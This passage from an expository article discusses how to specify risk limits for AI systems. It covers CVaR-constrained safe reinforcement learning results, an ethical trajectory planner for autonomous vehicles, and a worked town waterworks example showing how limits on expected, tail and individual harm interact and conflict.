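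McCarthy and colleagues also kept the tail of PointGoal1 within its limit, which Tetteh and Fleming could not do. Their budget of 10 for 400 steps was as strict per step as Tetteh and Fleming's, but they averaged over the worst half or quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth, trained for five times as many steps and changed the simulation's time step. ORAC had a reward of 34.2 with the limit on the worst half and 32.8 with it on the worst quarter, while SAC-Lagrangian, which broke both limits, had 35.1. In this setting, controlling the tail reduced the reward by at most 7 per cent.

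The stricter constraint reduced reward much more in a simulated building that had to keep its temperature steady through random power cuts. The reward was a penalty for drawing electricity from the grid. The penalty was 606 for SAC-Lagrangian, 1,299 for ORAC and 1,418 for WCSAC. ORAC and WCSAC kept the worst 5 per cent of episodes within the limit. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit even on average, so part of the difference comes from meeting any limit at all.

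Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, had earlier reported few violations and high rewards with a CVaR constraint, including ten episodes without a violation on a real wheeled robot. Robots trained with two other CVaR methods stayed at their starting positions. In the navigation tasks, Kim and Oh replaced the yes-or-no cost with one that rises gradually as the robot approaches an obstacle. This may make the tail easier to control, since the cost starts to rise before the robot does any damage.

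### Distributing risk among road users

Limits can also be combined with softer goals. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths for the next few seconds. For each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm (on a scale from 0 to 1) and takes the highest value along the path as that person's risk, R_i.

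A path counts as valid only if the risks stay below a maximum acceptable risk. This works like an individual risk bound for a single manoeuvre. Among the valid paths, the planner picks the one with the lowest total cost, which covers travel time, comfort and four aspects of risk:

- the average of all R_i
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest harm anyone could suffer, regardless of its probability
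- a discount for the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish version, which minimizes only the vehicle's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They gave the principles equal weight and left out responsibility, because the simulated traffic does not react to the vehicle. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower with the ethical planner, while the 100 highest risks to the vehicle were similar or slightly higher. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the vehicle, and in the few accidents they suffered about as much harm under both planners. TUM (2023), the team's university, said road tests would follow.

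The equality term can reward making somebody worse off, as can the penalty for singling people out that Beckers and colleagues consider. Suppose two road users have risks of 0.001 and 0.003. The average and the difference are both 0.002, so their sum is 0.004. Raising the lower risk to 0.003 increases the average to 0.003 but removes the difference, so the sum falls to 0.003. All else being equal, the planner would choose the more dangerous path, although it benefits nobody.

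Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the planner started a debate. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may sometimes conflict.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection, that the planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's point of view. It may calculate that overtaking in another driver's blind spot is safe, but the other driver doesn't know that and might react badly. Their planner estimates how well each road user can predict the vehicle's path and calculates a second risk from that person's perspective.

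In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that minimized the average of the vehicle's risk and other road users' risk raised the vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered that of other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent, compared with a planner that minimized only the vehicle's own. Ignoring the vehicle's own risk put it in much more danger without consistently making others safer. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, so these figures show how the planner behaves given such estimates, not how many injuries it would prevent.

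### A combined specification for the town

In the town, three limits together reject both the certain injury of a known resident and the stuck valve:

| Policy | E[H], at most 1 | CVaR at α = 0.01, at most 10 | Highest E[h_i], at most 0.01 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.4 | 0.001 | yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| C | 1 | 100 | 0.001 | no |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | yes |

The expected-harm bound makes no difference among these four policies, but the specification still needs it. A policy that injures ten randomly chosen residents every year has a CVaR of 10 and an individual risk of 0.01, so it would meet the other two limits. Keeping the limits separate also avoids Keeney's conflict between equalizing risks and avoiding catastrophes.

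The world model needs the distribution of H and each resident's expected harm. If the model is small enough to list its states, linear programming can find the best policy. For a fixed t, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the CVaR limit into

t + E[max(H − t, 0)] / 0.01 ≤ 10,

which is linear once the state includes a harm counter. The left side is never below t, so t can be at most 10. Harm comes in whole numbers, so the planner only has to solve eleven linear programs, for t from 0 to 10, and keep the best result. Replacing the individual risk bound with a separate CVaR limit for each resident would make the problem NP-hard.

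Policies A and D have an expected harm of exactly 1, the town's limit, which leaves no room for model error. If the town raised the limit to 1.1, both policies would pass as long as the model's distribution over the year's outcomes was within 0.00005 of the true one. In the worst case, expected harm would then be 1.05 and Policy A's CVaR about 9.4. It would be hard to show that a model is this accurate, so the town might have to accept a higher CVaR limit or make large accidents physically impossible.

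### When the limits conflict

Suppose a fault leaves the waterworks with only three options, each of which breaks a different limit:

| Option | E[H] | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Highest E[h_i] | Limit it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy B | 1 | 1 | 1 | individual risk |
| Policy C | 1 | 100 | 0.001 | CVaR |
| Shut down | 3 | 8.5 | 0.003 | expected harm |

Choosing at random does not help. Any chance of shutting down raises expected harm above 1. A mixture of B and C would have to use B less than 1 per cent of the time to protect the known resident, and more than 90 per cent of the time to meet the CVaR limit.

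The specification therefore needs a rule for which limit to relax first. If no valid path exists, the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues minimizes only the risk terms, ignoring travel time and comfort. Kim and Oh's algorithm ignores the reward and minimizes CVaR when it finds no policy that meets the limit. Both rules put safety before usefulness, but neither establishes which kind of safety matters most. In the town example, minimizing CVaR would select Policy B, which is certain to injure one resident, while minimizing the highest individual risk would select Policy C, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning everybody.

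One argument for relaxing the expected-harm limit first is that shutting down spreads the extra risk thinly over the whole town. But shutting down also causes two more expected injuries than the other options, and the argument would be much weaker if it caused two hundred more. A fixed order of priority doesn't account for that difference. The town could instead penalize each excess over a limit according to its size, but it would then have to decide how much extra expected harm to accept in exchange for a lower risk of catastrophe.

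It matters who makes these decisions because the limits protect different people. Under Policy B, 999 of the 1,000 residents face no risk, so if everyone knew who the victim was and voted in their own interest, B would easily beat A, C and D. A cap on individual risk can't protect that resident if a simple majority can lift it. The town should therefore fix the cap before anyone knows whom it will protect.

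Road traffic raises the same problem. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that road users, policymakers and society may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that authorities already set risk limits implicitly, for instance through speed limits. They want all road users to agree on the maximum acceptable risk and the weights, but also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose their own. Individual choice would be hard to reconcile with the planner's purpose, since passengers have an incentive to choose a vehicle that protects them at everyone else's expense.

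### Using up the permitted risk

A common objection to limits on risk is that a system may take as much risk as they allow. In the treatment example, the system chose the dangerous treatment just often enough to reach the limit. The combined specification allows this too. If Policy C supplies slightly more clean water than Policy D, the system can use C with probability 0.09 and D otherwise, which raises CVaR to 10 and leaves expected harm at 1. The town would face a 0.00009 chance of total poisoning in exchange for a little more water.

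The town has already declared this risk acceptable, but people usually accept a risk because they expect something in return, and a limit does not take into account whether the return is worth it.

A better reply is to keep penalizing the system for harm below the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues do this by including risk in the cost of valid paths. In the treatment example, a penalty above 200 per expected injury would stop the system from using the fast treatment. With a lower penalty, the system would use it up to the limit. The town has to choose the penalty, but the limit still holds if the penalty is too low.

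OQ-SAC also applies a fixed penalty to safety cost. On HalfCheetah its cost was zero, against a limit of 25, but in navigation it far exceeded the limit, so the penalty has to suit the task.

Designers can also train a system to a stricter limit than the one it has to meet. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah with a target of 10 instead of 25. The policy had a worst-tenth average of 0, but its return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. A target of 5 produced tail-safe policies on Hopper with both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, but no target they tried made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on HalfCheetah. Each of these results comes from a single training run. A stricter target also leaves room for model error, although a system could still use up whatever the target allows.

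Another option is to give up a little reward to reduce harm. The best treatment policy under the expected-harm limit has a reward of 8 and an expected harm of 0.01. If the system instead has to find the least harmful policy that achieves 95 per cent of that reward, it uses the fast treatment with probability 0.4, which lowers expected harm to 0.008.

Setting a separate limit for each system can also allow more total risk than anyone intended. If ten AI systems may each expose the same resident to an independent 0.01 risk of injury, her total risk can reach almost 0.1. To keep her total risk at 0.01, someone has to divide that 0.01 among the systems before their designers set the individual limits.
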